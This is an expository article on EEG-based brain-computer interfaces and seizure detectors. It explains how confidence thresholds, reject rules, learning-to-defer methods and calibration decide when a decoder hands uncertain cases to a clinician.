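# Deferring low-confidence decisions to clinicians in EEG-based brain-computer interfaces

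## How an EEG system can pass an uncertain decision to a person

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes, usually on the scalp. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands or other useful output, such as a cursor movement or a pulse to a paralysed muscle. Other programs mark seizures or stages of sleep in a recording. All of these systems make mistakes, but most can also estimate how likely each output is to be correct. The system can then act alone when the estimate is high and pass the case to a person when it is low. Whether the person can help depends on how soon the decision is due and whether anyone but the user could know the right answer.

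### From electrodes to muscle

After a stroke, some people can no longer lift one hand at the wrist but can still imagine lifting it. Imagining a movement without making it is called motor imagery. The area of the brain that controls movement produces EEG rhythms at 8–12 Hz (mu) and 13–30 Hz (beta), and both weaken while a person imagines moving (Koohi Ghamsari, Ghamkhari and colleagues, 2026, *EEG-Based Motor Imagery BCI Algorithms and Technologies*). For an imagined hand movement, the weakening is usually stronger on the side of the head opposite that hand. A decoder, a trained model that assigns a stretch of EEG to a class, can therefore distinguish "left hand" from "right hand" by comparing the two sides.

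In *Efficacy of brain-computer interface training with motor imagery-contingent feedback*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used a commercial system of this kind with people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. The patient wears a cap with 16 electrodes over the brain's movement areas, and an amplifier samples each electrode 256 times a second. Each trial starts with a beep. Two seconds later, an arrow and a spoken instruction indicate one hand, and the patient imagines bending that wrist back.

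The software first keeps only frequencies between 0.5 and 30 Hz, which removes slow drift and fast noise. It then applies common spatial patterns (CSP), a method that forms weighted sums of the electrode signals. It uses earlier calibration trials to set the weights so that each sum varies strongly for one hand and weakly for the other. The variance of a filtered signal measures its power, so CSP reduces the sixteen signals to a few numbers, called features, that track the strength of the rhythms. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then finds the axis along which the features of left and right trials separate best.

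The same two methods also yield probabilities. Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, used eight CSP filters and assumed that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Bayes' rule then gives

P(left | x) = p_L · f_L(x) / [p_L · f_L(x) + p_R · f_R(x)]

where x stands for the features of the new trial, f_L and f_R are the distributions fitted to past left and right trials, and p_L and p_R are the shares of each class. If the two hands are equally common and x falls where f_L is nine times as high as f_R, the probability of "left" is 0.9.

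The last step is the action. In the system that Kim and colleagues used, a current makes the wrist muscle contract and a virtual hand moves on the screen only while the decoded hand matches the arrow. The output updates five times a second for 4.5 seconds, or about 22 decisions per trial, and a session has 160 trials after 80 for calibration. Average accuracy was 71%. Errors may matter because the therapy depends on stimulation coinciding with the right brain activity. Patients whose stimulation depended on their imagery gained 0.52 points more wrist strength, on a scale of 0 to 5, than patients who received it regardless (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.00). This is weak evidence because the study had only 25 patients, and on a broader scale of arm function, only the group stimulated regardless of imagery improved significantly from its starting point.

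An earlier stroke trial stimulated the muscle only when the decoder was confident enough that the patient was trying to open the hand. Biasiucci, Leeb and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-actuated functional electrical stimulation elicits lasting arm motor recovery after stroke*, trained decoders to distinguish this attempt from rest. The system computed new features every 62.5 milliseconds, accumulated the probabilities over time, and began stimulation once the evidence for an attempt reached a set level. If seven seconds passed without enough evidence for either class, the trial counted as a "no-decision" and the system did not stimulate the muscle. On the calibration data, an average of 24% of trials ended that way.

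### Why decoders make mistakes

The skull and tissue weaken and blur the brain's signals before they reach the scalp. Blinks, jaw muscles and loose electrodes add unwanted signals, called artefacts. Therapists had to ask Biasiucci's patients not to blink, speak or move their heads during a trial.

People also differ in which decoding pipeline scores best for them. In *Subject-Level Heterogeneity in EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, Vasques, Barbaste and Oullier (2026) tested many pipelines on three public datasets of left-versus-right motor imagery. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best family of methods averaged about 60% in one dataset, 71% in another and 83% in a third, which had only four participants. Among the 109 people in the largest dataset, 93 different pipelines were the best for at least one person. Some of that variety must be luck, since each person's best was picked from over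 a thousand pipelines. Using one pipeline for everyone still kept 82% of the accuracy that each person's own best would have given.

A person's EEG varies from day to day. *A large EEG dataset for studying cross-session variability in motor imagery* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2022) covers 25 healthy volunteers recorded on five days. Decoders trained and tested within one day reached 68.8% accuracy. Those trained on the first day and tested on later days reached 53.7%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Retraining with other people's data and new labelled trials from the same person raised accuracy to 78.9%, so the loss can largely be repaired, but this requires more calibration. Accuracy can also be higher under more favourable conditions. In *A multi-day and high-quality EEG dataset for motor imagery brain-computer interface* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), it was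 85.3% for left versus right in young, healthy students.

Decoders are getting better. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models pretrained on large EEG collections with 25 models built for single tasks, and the pretrained models outperformed the others on most of the 57 tasks. Increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours improved performance by 6.7 percentage points when training and test data came from the same people, and by 4.2 points on new people. Even with gains of this size, decoders still make many errors that a safeguard could catch.

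### Ten trials and a threshold

The ten invented trials below illustrate the terms used in this field. In each one, a user steers a device left or right by motor imagery, and the system may act only when it is at least 80% confident. Suurmeijer and colleagues also use 80% as an example.

| Trial | Hand the user imagined | Decoder's output | Confidence | Correct? | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
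| 1 | Left | Left | 0.95 | Yes | Acts |
| 2 | Right | Right | 0.91 | Yes | Acts |
| 3 | Left | Left | 0.58 | Yes | Withholds |
| 4 | Right | Left | 0.62 | No | Withholds |
| 5 | Left | Left | 0.88 | Yes | Acts |
| 6 | Left | Right | 0.93 | No | Acts |
| 7 | Right | Right | 0.84 | Yes | Acts |
| 8 | Left | Right | 0.55 | No | Withholds |
| 9 | Right | Right | 0.71 | Yes | Withholds |
| 10 | Left | Left | 0.86 | Yes | Acts |

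The confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct, here the larger of the two class probabilities. The threshold is the confidence below which the system does not act on its output. The system abstains, or gives no output, on trials 3, 4, 8 and 9. If it also passes those trials to a named person who decides them, it defers. Many EEG studies drop the trials on which the system abstains, which leaves open whether a person would have done any better.

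Coverage is the share of cases the system decides by itself, in this example 6 of 10, or 60%. Selective error is the error rate among those cases, here 1 of 6, or 17%, compared with 30% if the system had acted on everything. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a general decision model, uses the same two formulas but calls the error rate "selective risk" and reserves "abstention" for models trained with an explicit "I don't know" answer. Designers can also fix a target coverage first and then look for the threshold that gives it, as in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025). In the table, any threshold from 0.72 to 0.84 gives 60% coverage. *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (Kim and Ko, 2025) applies this kind of trade-off to a decoder of spoken commands, which abstains according to a chosen balance of accuracy and coverage.

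The threshold in the table withholds four outputs, but two of them were right. It also lets through trial 6, where the output is wrong and the confidence is 0.93. This is a silent failure, in which the device moves the wrong way without referring the decision to a person or warning anyone. Even a flawless reviewer would not catch it, because the reviewer sees only the withheld trials. A stricter threshold does not necessarily help. At 0.90, the system acts only on trials 1, 2 and 6, and its selective error rises to one in three, which is worse than with no threshold. With only ten trials, that could be bad luck, but in larger samples too, a threshold's usefulness depends on how well confidence matches correctness.

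### Commands and recordings

EEG systems differ in how long they can wait for a person to decide. Interfaces that carry out a user's commands, such as those controlling a muscle stimulator, wheelchair or speller, have to respond within seconds, or the user can no longer connect a thought with its effect. Systems that read clinical EEG, such as seizure detectors and sleep stagers, often work on recordings that a person can review later. A bedside seizure alarm falls in between, since a nurse may have minutes to respond but not hours.

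Deferral has its clearest appeal in clinical reading. A neurologist typically needs about two hours to score one night of sleep, according to de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023) in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*. If a program scored four fifths of the night by itself and reading time fell in proportion, the neurologist would need about 24 minutes. The saving would probably be smaller, because a reader often needs to see the surrounding minutes to judge an unclear one.

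Low confidence does not have to lead to a clinician. A designer has several options:

- The system can do nothing and let the trial pass, as in the "no-decision" trials of the stroke study. This is cheap when the user can simply try again.
- It can collect more signal. Biasiucci and colleagues gave two patients 15 seconds instead of seven because they needed longer to produce a command. In a clinic the equivalent is another recording or a different test.
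- It can ask the user to confirm ("left?"). The answer needs a more reliable channel than the one in doubt, such as a switch or an eye movement, or else it costs another round of uncertain decoding.
- It can fall back to a safe default that the designers chose in advance. For a moving wheelchair that means braking, where "do nothing" could mean rolling on. For a seizure monitor the safer default may be to sound the alarm.
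- It can defer to a caregiver or clinician.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds a more powerful model as another possible recipient. That may lower the error rate, but the decision stays with software.

Most of these people cannot review most commands in time. No therapist can review five decisions a second, and even a seven-second trial leaves little time to notice a doubtful reading, interpret it and step in. In Biasiucci's trial, the therapists were in the room and watched a cursor, which the patients did not see, that showed the evidence building up. They started each trial with a key press, coached the patient and reset the threshold after every run of 15 trials, aiming for 10 to 12 stimulations. They supervised the system closely, but it did not pass uncertain trials to them for a decision, and the threshold was meant to keep the exercise hard but feasible. A caregiver who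 has a few minutes can check a spelled message before it is sent. A neurologist can usually review only recordings that can wait for hours.

### Who could know the answer

More time would not solve the problem for commands, because a clinician often has no way to find out what the user meant. A trained reader can judge from an EEG trace whether it shows a seizure, even if a colleague sometimes disagrees. But when the mu rhythm is ambiguous, a neurologist can no more tell from it whether the user meant "left" than the decoder can. In a training exercise, the therapist knows which hand the arrow named, but not whether the patient was imagining anything. Prasad, Herman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Applying a brain-computer interface to support motor imagery practice* that it is difficult to confirm a patient's engagement in imagery without an online measure, and they used EEG as that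 measure. A therapist who had to settle an uncertain trial would therefore have to rely on the same signal that caused the doubt. Outside training, there is no arrow either. A caregiver can usefully judge whether a movement would be safe or sensible at that moment, but would have to ask the user what they intended, and some users took up a BCI because they cannot easily reply.

De Jong and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the model, such as when it has seen too few similar patients, from uncertainty in the EEG recording, such as when an electrode came loose. An expert can help with the first kind, but if the problem is in the recording, a second look at it is in theory useless and the patient needs a new one. Current methods cannot reliably tell the two kinds apart in classification tasks, so a low confidence score does not show whether to call a clinician or repeat the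 test.

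## When handing over uncertain cases reduces errors

The right threshold depends on how much worse a mistake is than a withheld output. C. K. Chow derived this relation in 1957 for machines that recognise written characters, and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule is still the usual starting point. It assumes that all withheld outputs are equally bad, which is no longer true when the case passes to a person, who can also be wrong.

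### Chow's rule

Let c be the cost of a wrong output and r the cost of withholding one. Let p be the probability of the most likely class. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is c(1 − p). If it withholds, the cost is r. Acting is therefore at least as cheap when c(1 − p) ≤ r, or

p ≥ 1 − r/c

If steering a wheelchair the wrong way is five times as bad as making the user repeat the command, the system should act only when p, the probability of the most likely class, is at least 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.95. With two classes, p cannot fall below 0.5, so the system should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as a mistake.

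Designers often cannot state the costs of a mistake and a withheld output in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's approach with two that do not require a cost for withheld outputs. A designer can set the highest acceptable selective error and maximise coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective error. They proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system acts when its expected cost of error is below a cut-off. Cases exactly at the cut-off may need a random choice. A designer can therefore pick a threshold without specifying costs, but the choice still implies a ratio between them. For example, a threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if one mistake is as bad as ten withheld outputs.

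Chow's rule deals with cases that fall between known classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls rejecting these cases ambiguity rejection and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, which concerns input unlike the training data. A decoder can give a high probability to a novel input, and Chow's rule would then let the decoder act.

### A reviewer who can also be wrong

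When a person decides the withheld cases, the fixed cost r covers only the person's time. The person's mistakes cost as much as the system's. If h is the probability that the person gets this case wrong, the system should defer when

c(1 − p) > r + c·h

which is the same as p < 1 − r/c − h. Each percentage point of human error lowers the threshold by a point. If a mistake costs five times as much as a review and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the system should defer below 0.70 instead of 0.80. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a deferral cost of the same form, a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed charge. If reviews are free, the rule becomes the one that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved optimal: defer whenever the person is at least as likely to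 be right as the model.

In a hypothetical example, a decoder makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A confidence threshold keeps 600 of those decisions, including 48 errors, and defers the other 400 to clinicians. The decoder would have gotten 152 of the deferred decisions wrong.

| Decisions, from most to least confident | Number | Decoder's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the system | 600 | 48 | 8% |
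| Deferred, closest to the threshold | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Deferred, next group | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Deferred, least confident | 200 | 100 | 50% |

If the person errs on 10% of the deferred cases, they make 40 errors and the total is 48 + 40 = 88, less than half of the original 200. Part of this gain comes from the person's skill and part from sending them the cases the system was more likely to get wrong. If the system had deferred 400 decisions at random, it would have made about 120 errors on the rest, and the total would have been about 160.

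Deferral reduces errors only if the clinician makes fewer mistakes on the deferred cases than the decoder would have made, which is 152 out of 400, or 38%. A clinician guessing at ambiguous motor imagery trials would err on about half of them, raising total errors from 200 to about 248. Even a clinician who made no mistakes would leave the 48 errors in the cases the decoder did not defer.

The 38% is an average, so deferring some of the cases can add errors. If the person errs on 30% of every group, the total is 168, which is still below 200. But on the 100 cases closest to the threshold, the person makes 30 errors, while the decoder would have made 20. Leaving those cases to the decoder reduces the total to 158.

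Review costs lower the break-even point further. If a mistake costs 5 units and a review costs 1, the decoder alone costs 1,000 units. Deferring 400 cases to the person who errs on 10% costs 840, and the benefit disappears if that person's error rate reaches 18%. By the formula, deferral is worthwhile only where the decoder's error rate is above 30%, as it is in the last two groups in the table. Deferring only those 300 cases leaves 98 errors instead of 88 but has the lowest total cost, 790 units.

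All these totals assume that the reader is equally accurate on every group. That is optimistic for EEG, because poor recordings are hard for the reader too. The value of h on deferred cases may therefore be higher than the reader's error rate on ordinary recordings.

### Selective error at different levels of coverage

A single confidence threshold gives one pair of numbers, in this example 60% coverage and 8% selective error. To compare other thresholds, a researcher sorts all the decisions by confidence and accepts them one by one, starting with the most confident, while recording the error rate among those accepted so far. In the example, selective error rises to 9.7% at 70% coverage, 12.5% at 80% and 20% at 100%.

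Two reference lines help in reading such a curve. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, selective error would stay near 20% at every coverage. If the system ranked its decisions perfectly, it would accept all 800 correct ones before the first wrong one, so selective error would be zero up to 80% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a real system falls short of this ideal. It traces the shortfall to labels that the input does not fully determine, models too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the data. Better software cannot remove the first cause, for example when the EEG fits two imagined movements equally well.

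Each additional deferral tends to remove fewer errors than the last. In the table, the 200 least confident decisions contain 100 decoder errors, the next 100 contain 32 and the next 100 contain 20. When the probabilities are accurate, a case at a threshold of 0.80 is wrong one time in five, so raising the threshold slightly removes one decoder error for every five extra cases deferred. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's general version of this result, which is that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, measured there as a probability of error (0.20 in this case).

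Error estimates on these curves are less certain at low coverage, where fewer decisions are accepted. With 48 errors in 600 accepted decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the selective error is about 6% to 10%. With the same error rate in 60 accepted decisions, it would be roughly 1% to 15%. Many studies also reduce the curve to the area under it, which Franc and colleagues explain is the expected selective error when coverage is chosen at random. A clinic would work at one coverage, and a system with a smaller area can have a higher error there.

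### Ranking cases and stating true probabilities

A confidence score can be useful because it ranks cases well, with correct outputs tending to score higher than wrong ones, or because it is calibrated, so that outputs with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A score can have either property without the other. A decoder that is right on 80% of trials and reports 0.80 for every trial is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which trials to defer. Another decoder might report 0.99 for trials it gets right 85% of the time and 0.95 for trials it gets right 60% of the time, which is badly overconfident but still ranks the more accurate group higher.

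Chow's rule needs true probabilities. With a threshold of 0.80, the second decoder would act on both groups, including the one where it is wrong 40% of the time. But the probabilities do not have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a probability is known to exceed 0.80, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold.

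Recalibration usually does little for ranking. If a correction changes the scores but not their order, the system accepts the same cases at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three neural networks for image recognition. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a network's scores with one number, reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) but barely changed the distance from perfect ranking. Combining five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging their outputs changed the order of the cases.

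Becker, Vandecasteele and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with a Deferral Option and Low-Trust Filtering for Automated Seizure Detection*, scored each piece of an EEG recording by its distance from the boundary between "seizure" and "no seizure". Converting these distances into probabilities by temperature scaling made no difference to their deferral results, because they deferred a fixed share of each recording and the conversion kept the pieces in the same order of confidence.

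### A fixed cut-off or a fixed share

Becker and colleagues sent the same percentage of low-confidence segments to the reader for every patient. Chow's rule fixes the confidence cut-off and lets the number of deferrals vary. The two methods can select the same cases on a single dataset, since any percentage corresponds to some cut-off, but they select different cases when patients or recording conditions vary.

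Suppose a clinic sets a confidence cut-off that defers 40% of the segments in an average recording to a clinician. On a noisy night, more segments fall below the cut-off, and the clinician may have to check 70%. The error rate among the accepted segments stays near the clinic's target, provided the confidence scores are still calibrated on noisy data. If the clinic instead defers a fixed 40% of every recording, the system decides many doubtful segments without review on a noisy night. On a very clean recording, the clinician spends time on segments that the software could have handled.

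Deferring a fixed share of cases lets a clinic plan for the work, and it doesn't require calibrated confidence scores. It suits recordings that a clinician checks afterwards, such as overnight EEGs, because the software can rank all the segments by confidence before choosing which to defer. In a live interface, later trials aren't yet available to rank, so designers have to estimate a cut-off from earlier sessions and accept that the share will drift.

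### Missed seizures and false alarms

So far every mistake has counted equally, but for a seizure detector, a missed seizure is usually much worse than a false alarm. Let q be the probability that a segment contains a seizure, and suppose, again with invented numbers, that a miss has a loss of 50, a false alarm 4 and a review by a reliable reader 1. Reporting "no seizure" has an expected loss of 50q, which is below the loss from a review only when q is under 0.02. Reporting "seizure" has an expected loss of 4(1 − q), which is below 1 only when q is over 0.75. The system should defer segments with q between 0.02 and 0.75.

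The system needs to be 98% sure to dismiss a segment but only 75% sure to raise the alarm. A single threshold of 80% would be too low for dismissals and too high for alarms. It would dismiss a segment with a 15% chance of seizure, at an expected loss of 7.5 units, to avoid a review that counts as a loss of 1. It would also send the EEG reader a segment with a 78% chance of seizure, although raising the alarm would have a slightly lower expected loss.

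Rare events make a single threshold riskier still. Mozannar and Sontag tried confidence thresholding on chest X-rays, where most images do not show any given abnormality. The model became so confident in its negative answers that the method never deferred any of them, even when they were wrong. Seizures are also rare, with only 114 in the roughly 220 days of recordings that Becker and colleagues used. Their system always deferred segments in which the software had detected a seizure, whatever its confidence, and applied the confidence ranking only to the rest. The software could therefore dismiss segments by itself but could not confirm a seizure without review.

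Separate thresholds can also help when the different errors are equally harmful. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes one threshold per class. For example, if a decoder is overconfident about "left" but not about "right", a stricter threshold for "left" can compensate.

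There is no agreed way to weigh a missed seizure against a false alarm. *MOBA* (Guan, 2019) proposes a method that does not require that weighting in advance. The designer sets the maximum shares of true positives and true negatives that the system may defer. An algorithm then searches for pairs of thresholds at which neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate can be lowered without raising the other. Someone must still weigh misses against false alarms to choose a pair, but they can look at the actual error rates when they do.

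### When the reviewer runs out of time

At 30 seconds each, 400 reviews take more than three hours. If the person in the 1,000-decision example has time for only 200, the system should defer the 200 decisions on which the person improves most over the decoder. For a person who errs on 10% of every group, these are the decisions in which the decoder is least confident. The person then makes 20 errors and the decoder makes 100 on the other 800, for a total of 120. The first 200 reviews prevent 80 errors, and another 200 would prevent only 32 more. A shortage of time has the same effect as a higher penalty per review, since it lowers the confidence threshold until the deferrals fit into the working day.

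Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated human effort as a budget of this kind and tested the idea on retinal photographs, which were used to find patients whose diabetic eye disease needed a specialist. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, but on about 5% of the images the doctors were more likely than the algorithm to be right. Dividing the work optimally reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came because the algorithm freed doctors' time, so more of them could review each remaining image.

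The researchers ranked the images by the estimated difference between the doctors' error and the algorithm's. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the algorithm, but by less. It could pick out 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors, compared with 44% for the ranking that took the doctors into account. The doctors' answers came from grades already on file, so the experiment measures what a good division of labour could achieve but does not show how doctors would behave if a system handed them its hardest cases.

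### Learning where the person is better

A confidence threshold depends only on how likely the decoder is to be right, not on how likely the clinician is. Suppose a system is 60% sure about each of two EEG segments, and the clinician correctly classifies 95% of segments like the first but only 55% of segments like the second. A threshold would defer both or neither. If the burden of review is negligible, the system should defer the first and decide the second itself.

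In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a method called learning to defer. Training counts the model's loss on cases it decides and the person's loss on cases it defers, so the system learns to hand over cases where the person does better. They proved that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the person's loss is always the same. In their example, a skin cancer model has low confidence on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should still decide.

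The researchers tested the method on criminal justice and health insurance records with simulated decision-makers. One decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions for one group of people, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system deferred less often for that group and more often for the other. It was more accurate than ordinary abstention at the same rate of deferral, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker outperformed either alone.

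Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train such a system by adding a single output, "defer", to an ordinary neural network. Each training example consists of the input, the true label and the person's past decision. The loss for one example is

−log q(true label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] · log q(defer)

where the q values are the network's outputs, which add up to one. The first term rewards a high output for the true label, and the second rewards a high "defer" output only on cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs become proportional to the probability of each label and the probability that the person is right. If "seizure" has a probability of 0.6, "no seizure" 0.4 and the person is right 90% of the time, the three outputs are about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. "Defer" is the largest, so the person decides.

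A simpler method, similar to that of Raghu and colleagues, trains one model for the task and another to predict the person's errors, then compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model uses some of its limited capacity on cases the person could have handled. In their chest X-ray tests, the simulated expert was always right if the image showed a medical device and right 70% of the time otherwise. When each method used its best coverage, joint training beat the two-model method on all five findings, by 0.016 to 0.043 on a measure of how well the whole system separates positive from negative cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The advantage generally shrank when the expert was about equally good on all images, as one would expect, since there was less to learn about where to defer.

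Some of the reported gains also depend on more human work. On a set of everyday photographs with a simulated human labeller, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the two-model method, but it decided only 52% of the images without the labeller, compared with 79%. A clinic with too few clinicians to read EEGs might well prefer the two-model method, even though it is less accurate.

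Learning to defer also requires a record of the clinician's decisions on cases with known answers. Hospitals could build one for seizure reading, and CoDoC, a system for medical images, learns when to defer from such records. For motor imagery, such a record would be of little use because the clinician can only guess which movement the person imagined. Even a good record may not reflect how the next reader on duty would decide, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses, or how the same reader would decide once they know that the software was unsure.

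## How a confidence threshold can fail unnoticed

A threshold of 0.80 protects a user only if outputs with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. When confidence is higher than accuracy, wrong outputs can pass the threshold without review. The deferral rate can stay almost the same while this happens, so a clinic that monitors only that rate may not notice.

### Measuring calibration

A calibrated decoder's confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. An overconfident decoder is right less often than its scores indicate, so errors can pass the threshold without review. An underconfident decoder is right more often than its scores indicate, which wastes a reviewer's time on cases it would have got right.

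Hardly any two cases have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort cases into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, averages these gaps, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

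where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. The table shows 1,000 invented trials from a left-versus-right decoder.

| Confidence | Trials | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 400 | 0.60 | 236 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.96 | 344 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.054. Most of this seemingly small error comes from the top bin. With a threshold of 0.90, we would expect 16 errors among the 400 accepted trials based on their scores, but there are 56. If the top and bottom bins swapped gaps, the ECE would still be 0.054, but only 20 accepted trials would be wrong. A designer therefore needs to check the bins above the threshold as well as the ECE.

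Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose two patients each contribute half of a bin's trials, and the average confidence is 0.95 for each patient. If the decoder is right on every trial from one patient and on 90% of trials from the other, the bin's overall accuracy is 95%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then zero, even though the scores underestimate the decoder's accuracy for the first patient and overestimate it for the second.

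### Correcting confidence with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most popular way to correct a network's confidence, according to Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. A neural network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling adds a step before the softmax:

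1. Run the trained network on labelled cases that it did not see in training, and keep the logits.
2. Divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T, and apply the softmax.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average of −log(probability of the true label).
4. Use the same T for every new case.

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The highest logit stays the highest, so the predicted labels do not change.

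If a trial has a logit of 3 for "left" and 0 for "right", its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−3) = 0.95. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 lowers the confidence to 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. A system with a cut-off of 0.90 would act on this trial before the correction and defer it to a clinician afterwards.

With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the difference between the logits and T is the temperature. Changing the temperature changes the confidence values but not the order of the trials. A fixed cut-off of 0.90 therefore becomes stricter at T = 2, because only trials with a confidence of about 0.988 or more at T = 1 still reach it. A clinic that defers a fixed share of every recording, as Becker and colleagues did, would defer the same trials at either temperature.

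With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change how cases rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two cases with logits of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the system would accept the second case before the first. The researchers expect few such swaps, which fits their finding that temperature scaling hardly improved selection.

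Temperature scaling can correct the probabilities themselves very well. Most of the image and text classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 10% before correction. For one image network with 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. These results depend on the tuning data and the later data coming from the same distribution.

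The network must also make some mistakes on the tuning data. A seizure detector tuned on one quiet night could make none, simply because there were no seizures to miss. Mattei and Loureiro show that when the network makes no mistakes, the best-fitting T shrinks towards zero and every confidence moves towards 1. They suggest keeping T at or above 1 so that the correction can never raise confidence.

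### How wrong outputs get high confidence

Training can reward extreme probabilities. The usual training loss is −log(probability of the true label), which is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues observed one network whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities on the same test data got worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore keep an overconfident one. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the causes are not settled, since in some theoretical models calibration does not steadily worsen as the model grows. EEG decoders can also be poorly calibrated. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.410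 for one decoder.

Distribution shift can make a well-calibrated decoder overconfident, because accuracy may fall when the signals change while the confidence scores stay high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this on satellite images that the researchers corrupted more and more severely. On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. The gain shrank to zero as the corruption increased, and it turned negative for the most overconfident models, whose discarded predictions were more accurate on average than the ones kept. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert and Kobelke, 2023) compared confidence scores on four tasks under several kinds of shift, and none of the scores reliably prevented silent failures.

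Class probabilities must also add up to one, even when the input belongs to no class. A left-versus-right decoder has no output for a resting user or an electrode that fell off. In the Gaussian decoder described earlier, the probability of "left" is 0.9 whenever the "left" distribution is nine times as high as the "right" one, even if both are almost zero because the trial is unlike anything in the calibration data.

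In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that sorted typed requests by intent and acted only when its confidence score passed a threshold. When 30% of the requests matched none of the known intents, accuracy on the accepted requests fell to 75.3%, against a target of 90%. Adjusting for the new mix of requests raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests, and the adjustment required knowing the true mix.

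A neural network's confidence can miss changes in the input for a related reason. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes an image model that represents each picture by 768 numbers but reduces them to a single confidence value. For small changes to those numbers, only one direction out of 768 affects the confidence. An out-of-distribution check can use the other directions to find unfamiliar inputs, but a method that does this well may not be good at finding mistakes on familiar ones. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, and none of the advanced methods consistently beat the plain softmax probability at finding misclassified images.

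A low average error rate can hide a high error rate on a rare class. Suppose a seizure detector classifies 1,000 segments without deferring to a clinician, and 20 of them contain a seizure. If it misses 10 of those 20 and makes no other errors, its selective error is only 1%, even though it missed half of the seizure segments. Kim and Ko therefore reported acceptance and accuracy separately for each class of spoken command.

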